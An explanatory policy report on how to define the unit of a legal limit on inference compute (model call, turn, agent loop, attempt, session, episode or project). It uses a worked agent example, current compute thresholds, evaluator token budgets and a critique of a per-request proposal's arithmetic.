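# Defining the unit of an inference compute limit: query, task or agent episode

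## Inference compute and why a limit on it needs a unit

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, while training compute is the computation used to make it. A chatbot uses inference compute for every answer, and an AI system working alone on a long job uses it at every step. Laws on advanced AI set thresholds based on training compute. Since early 2025, several researchers have argued that these thresholds are incomplete, because anyone running a model can often get better results by using more computation on each job. One possible response is to limit inference compute per task, but drafters must define what counts as one task before they can set a meaningful number.

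### What one token costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small pieces of text that are often parts of words. It produces each new token with one forward pass, in which the computer runs the text so far through the model's parameters, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The software then adds the token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

The work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The Harvard JOLT Digest gives addition and multiplication as examples. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one of each, so a common estimate is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The estimate covers both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models the estimate counts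 only these active parameters. It leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which is minor in a short text and grows with length.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, or about 10^10 FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^13 FLOP. Training the model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the same paper. The model would have to write nearly 500 billion such answers before its inference compute equaled its training compute.

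### From one call to a whole job

A model call is one request sent to a model and the one response it returns. Calls used to take fairly little compute, and the amount was fairly uniform. That changed in late 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate working before it answers. These reasoning tokens take as much compute as any others, though the user may never see them. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 200-token answer produces about a hundred times as many tokens as the answer alone contains.

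An agent is a model run in a loop by software that lets it act through tools, see the results and continue, so one request can lead to many calls. Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program crashes. The software sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes an instruction to run the program. The software runs it, adds the error message to the text and calls the model again. The agent loop is the chain of calls from the first prompt until the agent stops. Each call includes most of the earlier text, and providers often store the intermediate results for that text to avoid computing them again. Tokens handled this way are cached tokens. Fresh tokens are those the model processes for the first time in a call, including the ones it writes.

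The agent may also start a subagent, another agent that does part of its work, such as searching the logs. It may make several attempts, each a complete try at the task, and keep only one. The user may close the program at night and resume the work in a new session, which is a stretch of work that the software treats as one conversation or run. An episode is everything the agent does from receiving the goal until it finishes, fails or is stopped, however many sessions that takes. The root instruction is the human request that led to all these calls.

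The effect of a legal cap on compute for "one task" depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a model call, an agent can make 200 calls, each just under the cap, and lawfully use almost 200 times the cap on one crashing program. If a task is an episode, the same agent has to stop after the first call or two. The cap is the same number in both cases, but the laws use different counting rules. A counting rule is the part of a legal definition that specifies which computation belongs to a unit.

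### What the law counts at present

No legislature seems to have faced this problem yet, because the laws in force use training compute thresholds, which are legal thresholds on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission restated this rule in its July 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reprinted. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

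Training compute suits regulators for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, points out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost, which keeps the burden on the richest firms. These advantages are weaker for inference compute. Nobody knows before a model's release how much inference compute customers will use.

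Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed three instruments in September 2026 and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. The three were the EU Act, the UK's non-statutory code of practice for frontier AI, and the American Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP and which President Trump has since revoked. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does require developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk, as Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Inference compute is therefore relevant once a model is in scope, but it does not count toward the threshold that determines whether a model is in scope.

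Ansari's survey leaves out the American states, where the pattern is much the same. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which covers the initial training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), all of which are forms of training. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

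Two proposals in Washington differ on whether to keep a compute threshold. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold, according to the law firm King & Spalding. A draft bill written by Anthropic would keep a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to the Trump adviser David Sacks, a critic of the bill, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks objects that this threshold will eventually cover small companies. In Brussels, experts and EU governments want the 10^25 figure updated, but the Commission has not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Sacks's objection and the EU dispute are both about how high the threshold should be. As of early December 2026, no known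 law or bill has a threshold that counts inference.

### Ord's argument

Much of the case for counting inference compute comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. He begins with a result OpenAI published alongside o1, its first reasoning model, which scored higher on a hard mathematics test as it spent more computation on each problem. Earlier work suggested that using ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times more computation in pre-training, the long first phase of training. If that ratio holds over a wide range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use 10,000 times its normal inference and perform like a model trained with 10^27. The smaller model would then match one well above both the EU and California training compute thresholds while itself remaining below them.

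Ord's early worry is that someone could multiply inference by a very large factor, perhaps 100,000, on a handful of important tasks, without doing so for every customer. A thief with stolen model weights who wants help towards a biological weapon has no need to serve millions of users. This worry points towards a limit *per task*, since the dangerous use could be too small a share of a provider's total traffic to notice.

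Ord has mixed feelings about the remedies. One is to keep the 10^26 FLOP training threshold and add a lower one, say 10^24 FLOP, for systems whose later training equips them for heavy inference. Ord thinks this would add complexity and make the threshold less clear, when clarity is its main strength. An advantage Ord does not mention is that this remedy still counts only training compute, so nobody has to define a task.

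Including inference compute in the threshold itself is harder. In the earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) objects that present thresholds separate models that could be dangerous from those that could not, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how somebody is using the model. The same model could be over the threshold one day and under it the next, which is a serious defect in a combined threshold. The objection doesn't defeat a per-task limit, which is explicitly a rule about use, but it does change what compliance involves. Somebody has to count the compute while the system runs, and they need to know when one task has ended and another has begun.

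### How much inference buys how much training

Whether a limit on inference compute is worth the trouble depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure this in August 2026, on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The data are public test results from the firm Artificial Analysis, matched to estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

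The headline figure comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 0.70, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference for one order of magnitude of training. However, the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders, while 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. Both values fall within the range of one to two orders that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023, so the general size of the effect looks right.

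The figure is still weak evidence. It rests on one score on one benchmark, and training compute for most closed models is itself a very uncertain estimate. Tokens are also a rough stand-in for FLOP. Models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less computation per token. For example, gpt-oss-20b has 3.6 billion active parameters and the larger gpt-oss model has 5.1 billion, so each token from the smaller model takes about 30% less computation. Replacing training with inference may therefore take fewer extra FLOP than the token counts suggest. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where a system generates many answers and keeps the best. Finally, the token counts are totals for a full benchmark run of many questions, so a drafter cannot take a per-task number directly from them.

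The finding of diminishing returns is better supported, because it appears on all four benchmarks and in every release period. Scores rise as models use more tokens, then flatten or fall. At any given token budget, models with more training score higher. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful and that the evidence slightly weakens Ord's example of a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 one.

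At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of training, matching a jump of three orders in training compute would take about 16,000 times more inference. At 1.16, it would take about 3,000 times more. Ord's guess of 10,000 lies between the two, so Ord's example would be about right if the rate held all the way. It may not hold, because the smaller model may stop improving long before that point. This plateau is becoming less reassuring, however, as models become able to use more inference. Ord points to OpenAI's o3, which could make use of 10,000 times more computation than the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the token budget at which scores peak has generally grown from one half-year to the next. Newer models also score higher on the same number of tokens, so the right level for any limit depends on the model and falls as models grow more efficient.

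The gains also vary by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. A single cap would therefore limit some kinds of work and barely affect others.

### The view that inference is someone else's business

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues accept that heavier inference might let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. But they expect others to adopt these techniques downstream, after the developer has finished, so they would exclude them from thresholds aimed at model developers. They would count inference that feeds back into training as training compute. They add that a combined measure of training and downstream inference could still be useful in some contexts. These are the views of four outside experts,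 and the Centre published them with a note that they do not represent the views of the Commission or the editors.

This seems a fair reading of the EU Act, which places its duties on the provider of a model. A customer who runs that model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute is a different party. But the argument only concerns who should be responsible for the computation, and leaves open whether anyone should be. It also fits poorly when the developer sells the heavy inference itself. Ord's example is OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, which may well outperform a system pre-trained on 10^26 FLOP while staying under that threshold. A per-task limit would have to bind whoever runs the model, whether that is the developer, a cloud company or a person with their own chips. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), who list inference among the loopholes in training thresholds, have proposed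 counting it per request.

### Computation per task, in total and per second

Three different quantities go by the name of inference compute, and a draft that slides between them will catch the wrong thing.

Computation per task is the number of FLOP used for one job, however long it takes. Computation for all users together is the total FLOP a provider uses in a day or a year. Either can change without the other. Ord observes that if each task uses 100 times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. The provider's total would stay the same while computation per task rose a hundredfold, so a cap on the total would not prevent the increase. The same cap might well stop a popular chatbot that only answers small questions for a great many people.

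Computation per second, written FLOP/s, is a rate that describes hardware better than it describes work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a compute threshold can be either a total or a rate. The proposals they collect, none of them law, include caps of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Executive Order 14110 had a trigger for data centres at 10^20 FLOP/s of theoretical capacity, as well as one for training at 10^26 FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes both of the order's figures in "FLOPs", though the first is a rate and the second is a total.

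A cap on computing speed limits the total compute a job can use only if the job has a deadline. A data centre running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, and one running at a tenth of that speed does the same work in about twelve days. Limiting the total compute used by an agent that can wait therefore requires a cap on the whole job. As of early December 2026, no known law imposes such a cap, so a drafter has no statutory definition of a task to copy.

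## Candidate units, from one model call to a whole project

No statute offers a unit to copy, but a drafter can look at how AI companies divide up work in their product documentation, where they need units for bills and spending limits. There is also one worked-out proposal: *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) would measure inference compute for each request and convert any excess over a normal level into training compute. Both sources are useful mainly as warnings, because the companies use the same words for very different amounts of work, and the proposal's normal level for a request is actually the compute needed for one token.

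### The example job

The candidate units are easier to compare on a single job with fixed numbers. The job here is illustrative, and nobody has measured it.

A company wants an agent to find and repair a fault in a large program. The agent's model has 100 billion active parameters, so processing each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The agent starts from a prompt of 10,000 tokens and makes 50 model calls, writing 1,000 tokens in each. After each of the first 49 calls, the software runs a tool and adds 1,000 tokens of results to the text. The 50th call produces the final answer.

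That makes one agent loop. It processes 109,000 fresh tokens, of which 10,000 are in the prompt, 50,000 are written by the model and 49,000 come from tool results. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the loop takes 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP.

A lead agent shares the job with four subagents, and each of the five runs one such loop. The company makes three attempts in one session and keeps only the last result. The repair is part of a project that takes ten such sessions.

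### The model call

A model call starts when a request arrives and ends when the response is finished. Whoever runs the model can observe both, because their machines do the computing. Providers already count the tokens in each call for billing, and they can also enforce a limit on each call. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives Claude models a token allowance for a long job, but the allowance is advisory and Claude may exceed it. Anthropic does enforce a limit on the tokens Claude writes in each call, and cuts off the response when it reaches that limit.

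Ansari proposes moving regulation from the training run to the inference call but sees two difficulties. Programs generate huge numbers of calls, so identity checks designed for a few large training customers are hard to apply. Monitoring individual calls also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

The call is also a poor match for a task, because agents normally split their work into many calls. In the example loop, every call after the first adds 2,000 fresh tokens, about as many as a modest exchange with a chatbot, so a per-call cap would treat the two alike. Larger units avoid this problem, but someone has to count the calls and know which ones belong to the same unit.

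### Who can link the calls

How easily a provider can reconstruct a whole job depends on where the agent's software runs. OpenAI offers developers three ways to build an agent. With its Agents API, OpenAI runs the agent and saves its progress. With its Agents SDK, a software kit, the agent runs inside the customer's own application. With its Responses API, the customer calls the model directly and normally runs everything else. A provider in OpenAI's position could reconstruct the job fairly easily in the first case, but might receive only separate calls in the other two.

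Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, reports that the company has no reliable way to group independent requests from API customers into sessions. The company therefore analysed 998,481 tool calls from those customers one at a time. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could follow work from start to finish, even across sessions.

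The customer can also interrupt the count by accident. Long conversations fill the space a model can read, so a customer's software may replace the earlier part with a summary. Anthropic's server then has no record of how much of the task budget the agent had spent, and the customer has to supply the figure. That is fine for a tool that helps customers save money, but a legal limit would need some check on the figure, since the customer would have a reason to understate it.

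Ansari finds the available mechanisms ready for use only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A determined user could spread calls over many accounts, and every unit larger than a call is vulnerable to this to some degree.

### The user turn and the agent loop

A user turn begins when a person sends a message and ends when the system returns control to that person. When one person talks to one agent, the turn and the agent loop usually contain the same calls. They differ when the agent starts subagents, because each subagent runs its own loop. One attempt at the example job could be a single user turn containing five loops.

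Anthropic's task budget is a working example of a limit on a loop. It covers everything Claude does in response to a user message that carries no tool results. Anthropic illustrates it with a security check that takes three requests to the model. The customer's software resends the growing conversation with each request, but each token counts against the budget only once. The model writes 15,000 tokens and receives 4,000 tokens of tool results, so the check uses 19,000 tokens of the budget. The fresh-token count for the example job follows the same rule.

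A loop has a clear end, which is the first response that contains no tool call. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to its kit for building agents, the software then issues a message with the tokens used and the cost, which an auditor could use.

The start of a turn is less clear, because people interrupt agents while they work. OpenAI's Agents API treats a message sent to a working agent as part of the current turn, and a message sent to an idle one as the start of a new turn. GitHub's older billing rules for its coding assistant, Copilot, which still apply to some annual subscribers, instead count each comment that steers a working cloud agent as a further request. Approvals raise a similar question, and OpenAI's *Running agents* advises treating them as pauses in a run. Some loops start without a new message. OpenAI's glossary for its coding agent, Codex, includes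 a "heartbeat", which wakes the agent in the same conversation on a schedule.

A user can also begin a new turn just to get a new allowance. When an agent stops because its task budget has run out, the user can send the word "Continue." and Anthropic's system starts a fresh budget. (For now, the countdown still includes earlier history that remains in the conversation.)

Turns vary widely in length. In Anthropic's study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months before. Between August and December, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people intervene less often, each turn contains more work, so the same per-turn cap becomes stricter.

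GitHub found that the number of turns is a poor guide to computation. Its older rules charged for each prompt a user sent and nothing for the steps the agent then took by itself. At the model's standard rate, the four cents charged for an extra request would have paid for either one short question or the whole example loop. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same, called the arrangement unsustainable, and moved most customers to token-based charges from 1 June. A law that limited the number of requests would have the same flaw, but a compute cap per turn would not, because it would count the FLOP inside each turn.

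### The attempt

An attempt at the example job includes all five loops, one for the lead agent and one for each of its four subagents. The attempt is worth considering as a unit because it is the smallest one that contains all the work behind one result. If a drafter caps each loop separately, an agent can multiply its allowance by starting more subagents.

The software that starts the subagents can observe an attempt. Anthropic's kit applies a spending cap to the lead agent and its subagents together. When they reach the cap, the kit refuses to start more subagents and stops any still running in the background. One of the kit's usage figures covers only the main loop, while another covers the whole group. A company that reported the first figure for the example would leave out four of the five loops.

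It is harder to say when one attempt ends and another begins. If the company discards a result and reruns the job, the logs will show a restart. But an agent may also abandon its approach halfway through a loop, undo its changes and start again. That is arguably a second attempt, though the logs may not record it as one. A cap on each attempt also lets a user make as many attempts as they can pay for.

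### The session

*Session*, part of Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit, defines a session as a single conversation thread between a user and an agent. Software records sessions precisely, usually with an identification number, so they are easy to audit wherever someone keeps the records.

The session is a problematic unit because the user decides where it stops. OpenAI's Agents API keeps the conversation and saved work so that a customer can return to the same session later. It also lets customers schedule recurring work, and each run can either open a new session or continue an existing conversation. Depending on the setting, a daily job could be one session a year or 365. Anthropic's kit lets a user resume a session or fork it, which creates a branch and leaves the original unchanged. A drafter would have to decide whether computation used before the fork counts toward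 the branch's limit.

A cap per session could restrict the wrong users. Someone who asks unrelated questions in one chat for a year might reach it, while an agent that opens a new session for each step would not.

### The episode and the project

The episode comes closest to what people usually mean by a task, because it can continue across sessions. It therefore suits Ord's concern about a few important tasks, each of which may take many sessions.

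An episode's boundaries depend on what the person asked for. If the company in the example gives the agent one repair at a time, each session is a complete episode. If it hands over the whole project at the start and the agent resumes it each morning, all ten sessions form one episode. The total computation is the same, but the single episode is ten times larger than each of the separate ones. A company facing a cap on each episode would quickly learn to give its instructions in small pieces. Anthony Aguirre's approach would draw the boundary by causal descent, meaning by which computation led to which.

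A provider can observe an episode only if it can link sessions, as Anthropic can for Claude Code. Often only the customer knows that Tuesday's session served the same goal as Monday's.

A project is all the work towards some larger aim, and it may include several goals, people and AI providers. In principle it is the hardest unit to evade, because splitting the work into smaller instructions doesn't avoid the limit. But a project has few clear boundaries. A company's project to maintain its software may last as long as the software does, so ordinary work would eventually reach any fixed cap. Product documentation gives little help in setting the boundaries. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines a project as the codebase or folder in which the agent works, which has no end date.

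### One word for several units

No industry term has a settled enough meaning to let a drafter avoid these difficulties. "Turn" is the least settled, because both Anthropic and OpenAI use it for a single step in some documents and for a whole loop in others.

Anthropic's guide to its agent kit defines a turn as one round trip, in which the model responds and the software runs any tools the model called. The documentation for task budgets uses "turn" for the entire loop. The guide is also inconsistent, since "turn" must mean the entire loop where it explains that a message may still be waiting when "a turn" ends at the limit on turns, and that the software then starts a new turn and a new count. The limit counts only round trips that use a tool, so the example loop has 50 turns by the guide's definition, of which 49 count toward the limit.

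OpenAI also uses "turn" in two ways. The reference manual for its Agents SDK defines a turn as one AI invocation, including any tool calls, but *Running agents* counts one complete run as a turn, however many times the software calls the model. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* also uses the larger meaning, as does *Prompt Turn*, part of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, each model call appears in the log as a turn.

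Google's Agent Development Kit has the tidiest scheme. A step is one model call and any tool calls that result. One or more steps make up an agent call, and one or more agent calls make up an invocation, which runs from a user's message to the final response. But OpenAI uses "invocation" for the small unit.

| Term | Source | What one unit covers | Units in the example loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Anthropic, agent kit | One model response and its tools | 50 |
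| Turn | Anthropic, task budgets | The work that follows a user message | 1 |
| Turn | OpenAI, SDK reference | One AI invocation and its tools | 50 |
| Turn | OpenAI, *Running agents* | One run, up to the final answer | 1 |
| Turn | GitHub, agent loop | One model call | 50 |
| Request | Anthropic, task budgets | One model call | 50 |
| Request | GitHub, older billing | One prompt from a user | 1 |
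| Step | Google, agent kit | One model call and its tools | 50 |
| Invocation | Google, agent kit | User message to final response | 1 |

"Task" is also an ambiguous unit. Anthropic's task budget applies to one loop. OpenAI's Codex glossary defines a task as the unit of work a user asks Codex to complete, so the user decides how large it is.

These differences would decide whether a company complied with the law. Under a cap of 10^16 FLOP per turn, the example loop would break the cap if a turn is the whole loop, because the loop uses 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP. It would comply if a turn is a single model call, because every call in the loop is well under the cap. A company could defend either reading by pointing to its own documentation.

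### The per-request proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos start with the computation used for each user request, which they call inference compute per request. They want to count only unusually heavy inference, so they need a normal level to compare it with.

Pistillo and Villalobos derive the normal level of inference compute from compute-optimal training, which balances model size and training data to get the most out of a fixed amount of training compute. In this balance, training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the number of parameters. The compute for one token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, at least in short texts, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also notes. Normal inference compute should therefore grow roughly with the square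 root of training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put it at about 10^11 FLOP.

They then convert any excess into training compute. Two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference compute are equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Performance usually stops improving after that, except in mathematics and coding, where five to six orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to three to four of training. Part of the evidence comes from repeated sampling on a mathematics benchmark, where generating ten times as many answers helped about as much as using five times the training compute. The rates are consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's later figures.

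Under the proposal, a model crosses a training threshold if its excess inference compute, converted to training compute, would bring its total above the threshold. In an example that Pistillo and Villalobos describe as purely illustrative, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a normal inference level of 10^11, but its developer uses 10^15. They count the excess as three orders of magnitude, equivalent to two orders of magnitude of training compute. This raises the model's total to 10^26 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25.

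They also raise two doubts about the proposal. Developers may not use the loophole much, because heavy inference is expensive. Enforcement could also be difficult in mathematics and coding, where the larger savings would bring hundreds of models trained with only 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP within reach of a threshold.

### Checking the arithmetic

Pistillo and Villalobos describe an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The 10^15 may be a typing error, because they use 10^14 earlier in the same section, and three is correct for that figure. The error doesn't change the result, because four orders of magnitude of extra inference would still be worth at least two orders of magnitude of training at their rates.

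The wording also needs correcting. They write that the excess should be "added" to training compute, but adding 10^15 to 10^24 changes it by one part in a billion. They mean the training figure should be multiplied by 100.

The normal level is a more serious problem because Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from the compute for one token and then apply it to a request, without multiplying by the number of tokens. A common rule for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens of data per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with N parameters then needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP to train. Setting this equal to 10^24 gives about 91 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, one token takes about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, so the normal level of "around" 10^11 is the compute for a single token.

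This changes what the proposal would catch. If the normal level is one token, the excess equals the number of tokens in the request. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens is then three orders of magnitude above normal, which the rule would treat as equivalent to two more orders of magnitude of training compute. Any compute-optimal model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would therefore cross the EU threshold as soon as it wrote such an answer. Pistillo and Villalobos can hardly have intended this, since they expect heavy inference to be expensive enough to deter some developers.

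The baseline fits some current models even less well. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most models depart from compute-optimal training. By their square-root rule, gpt-oss-120b, trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would have a normal level of roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP. It actually uses about 10^10 FLOP per token, so it could write about 20 tokens before reaching that level. A drafter would do better to start from the model's actual compute per token.

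The obvious fix is to define a normal request as, say, 1,000 tokens, which raises the point at which inference is three orders of magnitude above normal from 1,000 tokens to a million. But the drafter still has to define a request, and the example job, whose model is about the size of the one in the proposal, shows how much the definition matters. If the whole loop is one request, its 109,000 fresh tokens are about 100 times the normal level, which is equivalent to roughly two orders of magnitude of training compute and takes the model over the EU threshold. If each call is a request, every call after the first is only twice the normal level, and the effect is small. Pistillo and Villalobos also leave open whether to use the developer's default setting, the average customer's request or the heaviest request anybody makes.

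Another way of combining the two kinds of compute has the same weakness. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If a regulator measures inference by the 1,000-token request instead of by the token, the inference logarithm rises by three. The regulator could correct for that constant difference by moving the threshold. This correction doesn't work between calls and loops, because the number of calls per loop varies. A quick question may take an agent one or two calls, while the example loop takes 50.

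## How evaluators and energy auditors already measure a task

Any test of an AI agent needs a rule for when to stop the agent, so evaluators have had to decide how much work one try at a task may involve and how to count it. Researchers who measure the energy use of AI face a similar choice because they have to pick a unit to divide the total by. Both groups have published numbers for purposes other than lawmaking, but a drafter can still check them against the example job.

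### Token budgets for one attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most detailed rules for token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The budget covered everything the tested model read and wrote, including its reasoning.

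The rule applies to each attempt, and evaluators run several attempts per task. On the five main benchmarks, each model tried each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. With a budget of 30 million tokens per attempt, a model could use 300 million on one programming task and stay within the rule. Each attempt used one agent in a simple loop, so the rule was never applied to subagents.

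The budget excludes tokens used by a second model that grades some of the answers and checks whether the agent is repeating itself. That makes sense in a test, where the second model belongs to the examiner. In a commercial system, that model would be part of the product, and exempting it would encourage companies to relabel other work as checking.

An attempt ends when the tokens run out, when the agent gives essentially the same answer three times in a row, or when it learns that its answer is correct. An agent that runs out of tokens keeps credit for any correct answer it already submitted. About a third of the attempts without feedback ran out of tokens on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with at most 8% on the other four main benchmarks.

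AISI's budgets count total tokens, which appear to include the earlier conversation each time it is sent again with a new call, so the total can be far larger than the number of new tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, use about 473,000 tokens and that 250 turns use about 16 million. Five times as many turns use 34 times as many tokens, which is roughly what we would expect if a growing conversation were counted again at every turn.

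Counted this way, the example loop uses 3 million tokens instead of 109,000. Over 50 calls, the model reads 2.95 million tokens, nearly all of which it has already processed, and writes 50,000. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which would stop the example agent during its 46th call, after about 100,000 fresh tokens. Many of the repeated tokens may be cached, so total tokens are a poor guide to computation.

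### Other limits, and how the example job fares

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, also sets its limits per attempt. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times, with a token limit and a time limit on each run, and then checking whether the tokens were sufficient.

In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, because METR's software used more tokens for each action with this model. OpenAI's interface had no setting for requesting several alternative responses at once. If a legal limit were set in tokens, a change of interface could push a job over the limit without any change in the work.

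When METR compared budgets, it counted unfinished runs as failures. Its software also reminds an agent to submit its solution when few tokens remain, and some models' scores rise at that point. A legal cap could similarly lead agents to submit whatever they have just before the limit.

Other evaluators count steps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of cyberattack skills, allows 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for longer attacks across internal machines, with a two-hour limit on each task. Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, allows 1,000 turns.

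The table applies these limits, except time limits, to the example job, on the assumption that the token budgets count total tokens and that the count for an attempt includes its subagents. The attempt then uses 250 calls and 15 million tokens.

| Evaluator | Limit | One loop (50 calls, 3 million tokens) | One attempt (250 calls, 15 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, time horizons | 2.5 million tokens | Stopped | Stopped |
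| McFadyen and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million tokens | Allowed | Allowed |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 million tokens | Allowed | Allowed |
| *AgentCyberRange*, websites | 150 steps | Allowed | Stopped |
| *AgentCyberRange*, internal machines | 500 steps | Allowed | Allowed |
| Irregular | 1,000 turns | Allowed | Allowed |

### What a larger budget changes

AISI chose its 2.5-million-token cap to compare models, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. It uses the cap when estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it can complete with a given success rate. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and without the cap the newest models succeed on its tasks too often for it to calculate a horizon.

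Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI also runs a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 joint study with Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore helps about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens.

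Cyberattack skill is one hazard a limit might target, but larger token budgets have had mixed results in other fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared larger budgets with the ones evaluators normally use. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points, though that figure is based on 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a medical test, scores barely changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens.

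The size of the gain also depends on which budget counts as normal. For TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues put the normal range at 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens. Raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens adds only 1.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on programming tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so most of that gain probably comes within the normal range.

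This complicates the proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, because the normal level of inference varies by a factor of eight even for one well-known benchmark. Published reports offer limited help, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit, and 57 gave no cost limit.

### Task length in human hours

Time horizons are poorly suited to setting a compute limit because they measure human work. METR (2026) explained in January that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, and that people often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task that takes a person two hours therefore has no fixed running time or number of FLOP for an AI.

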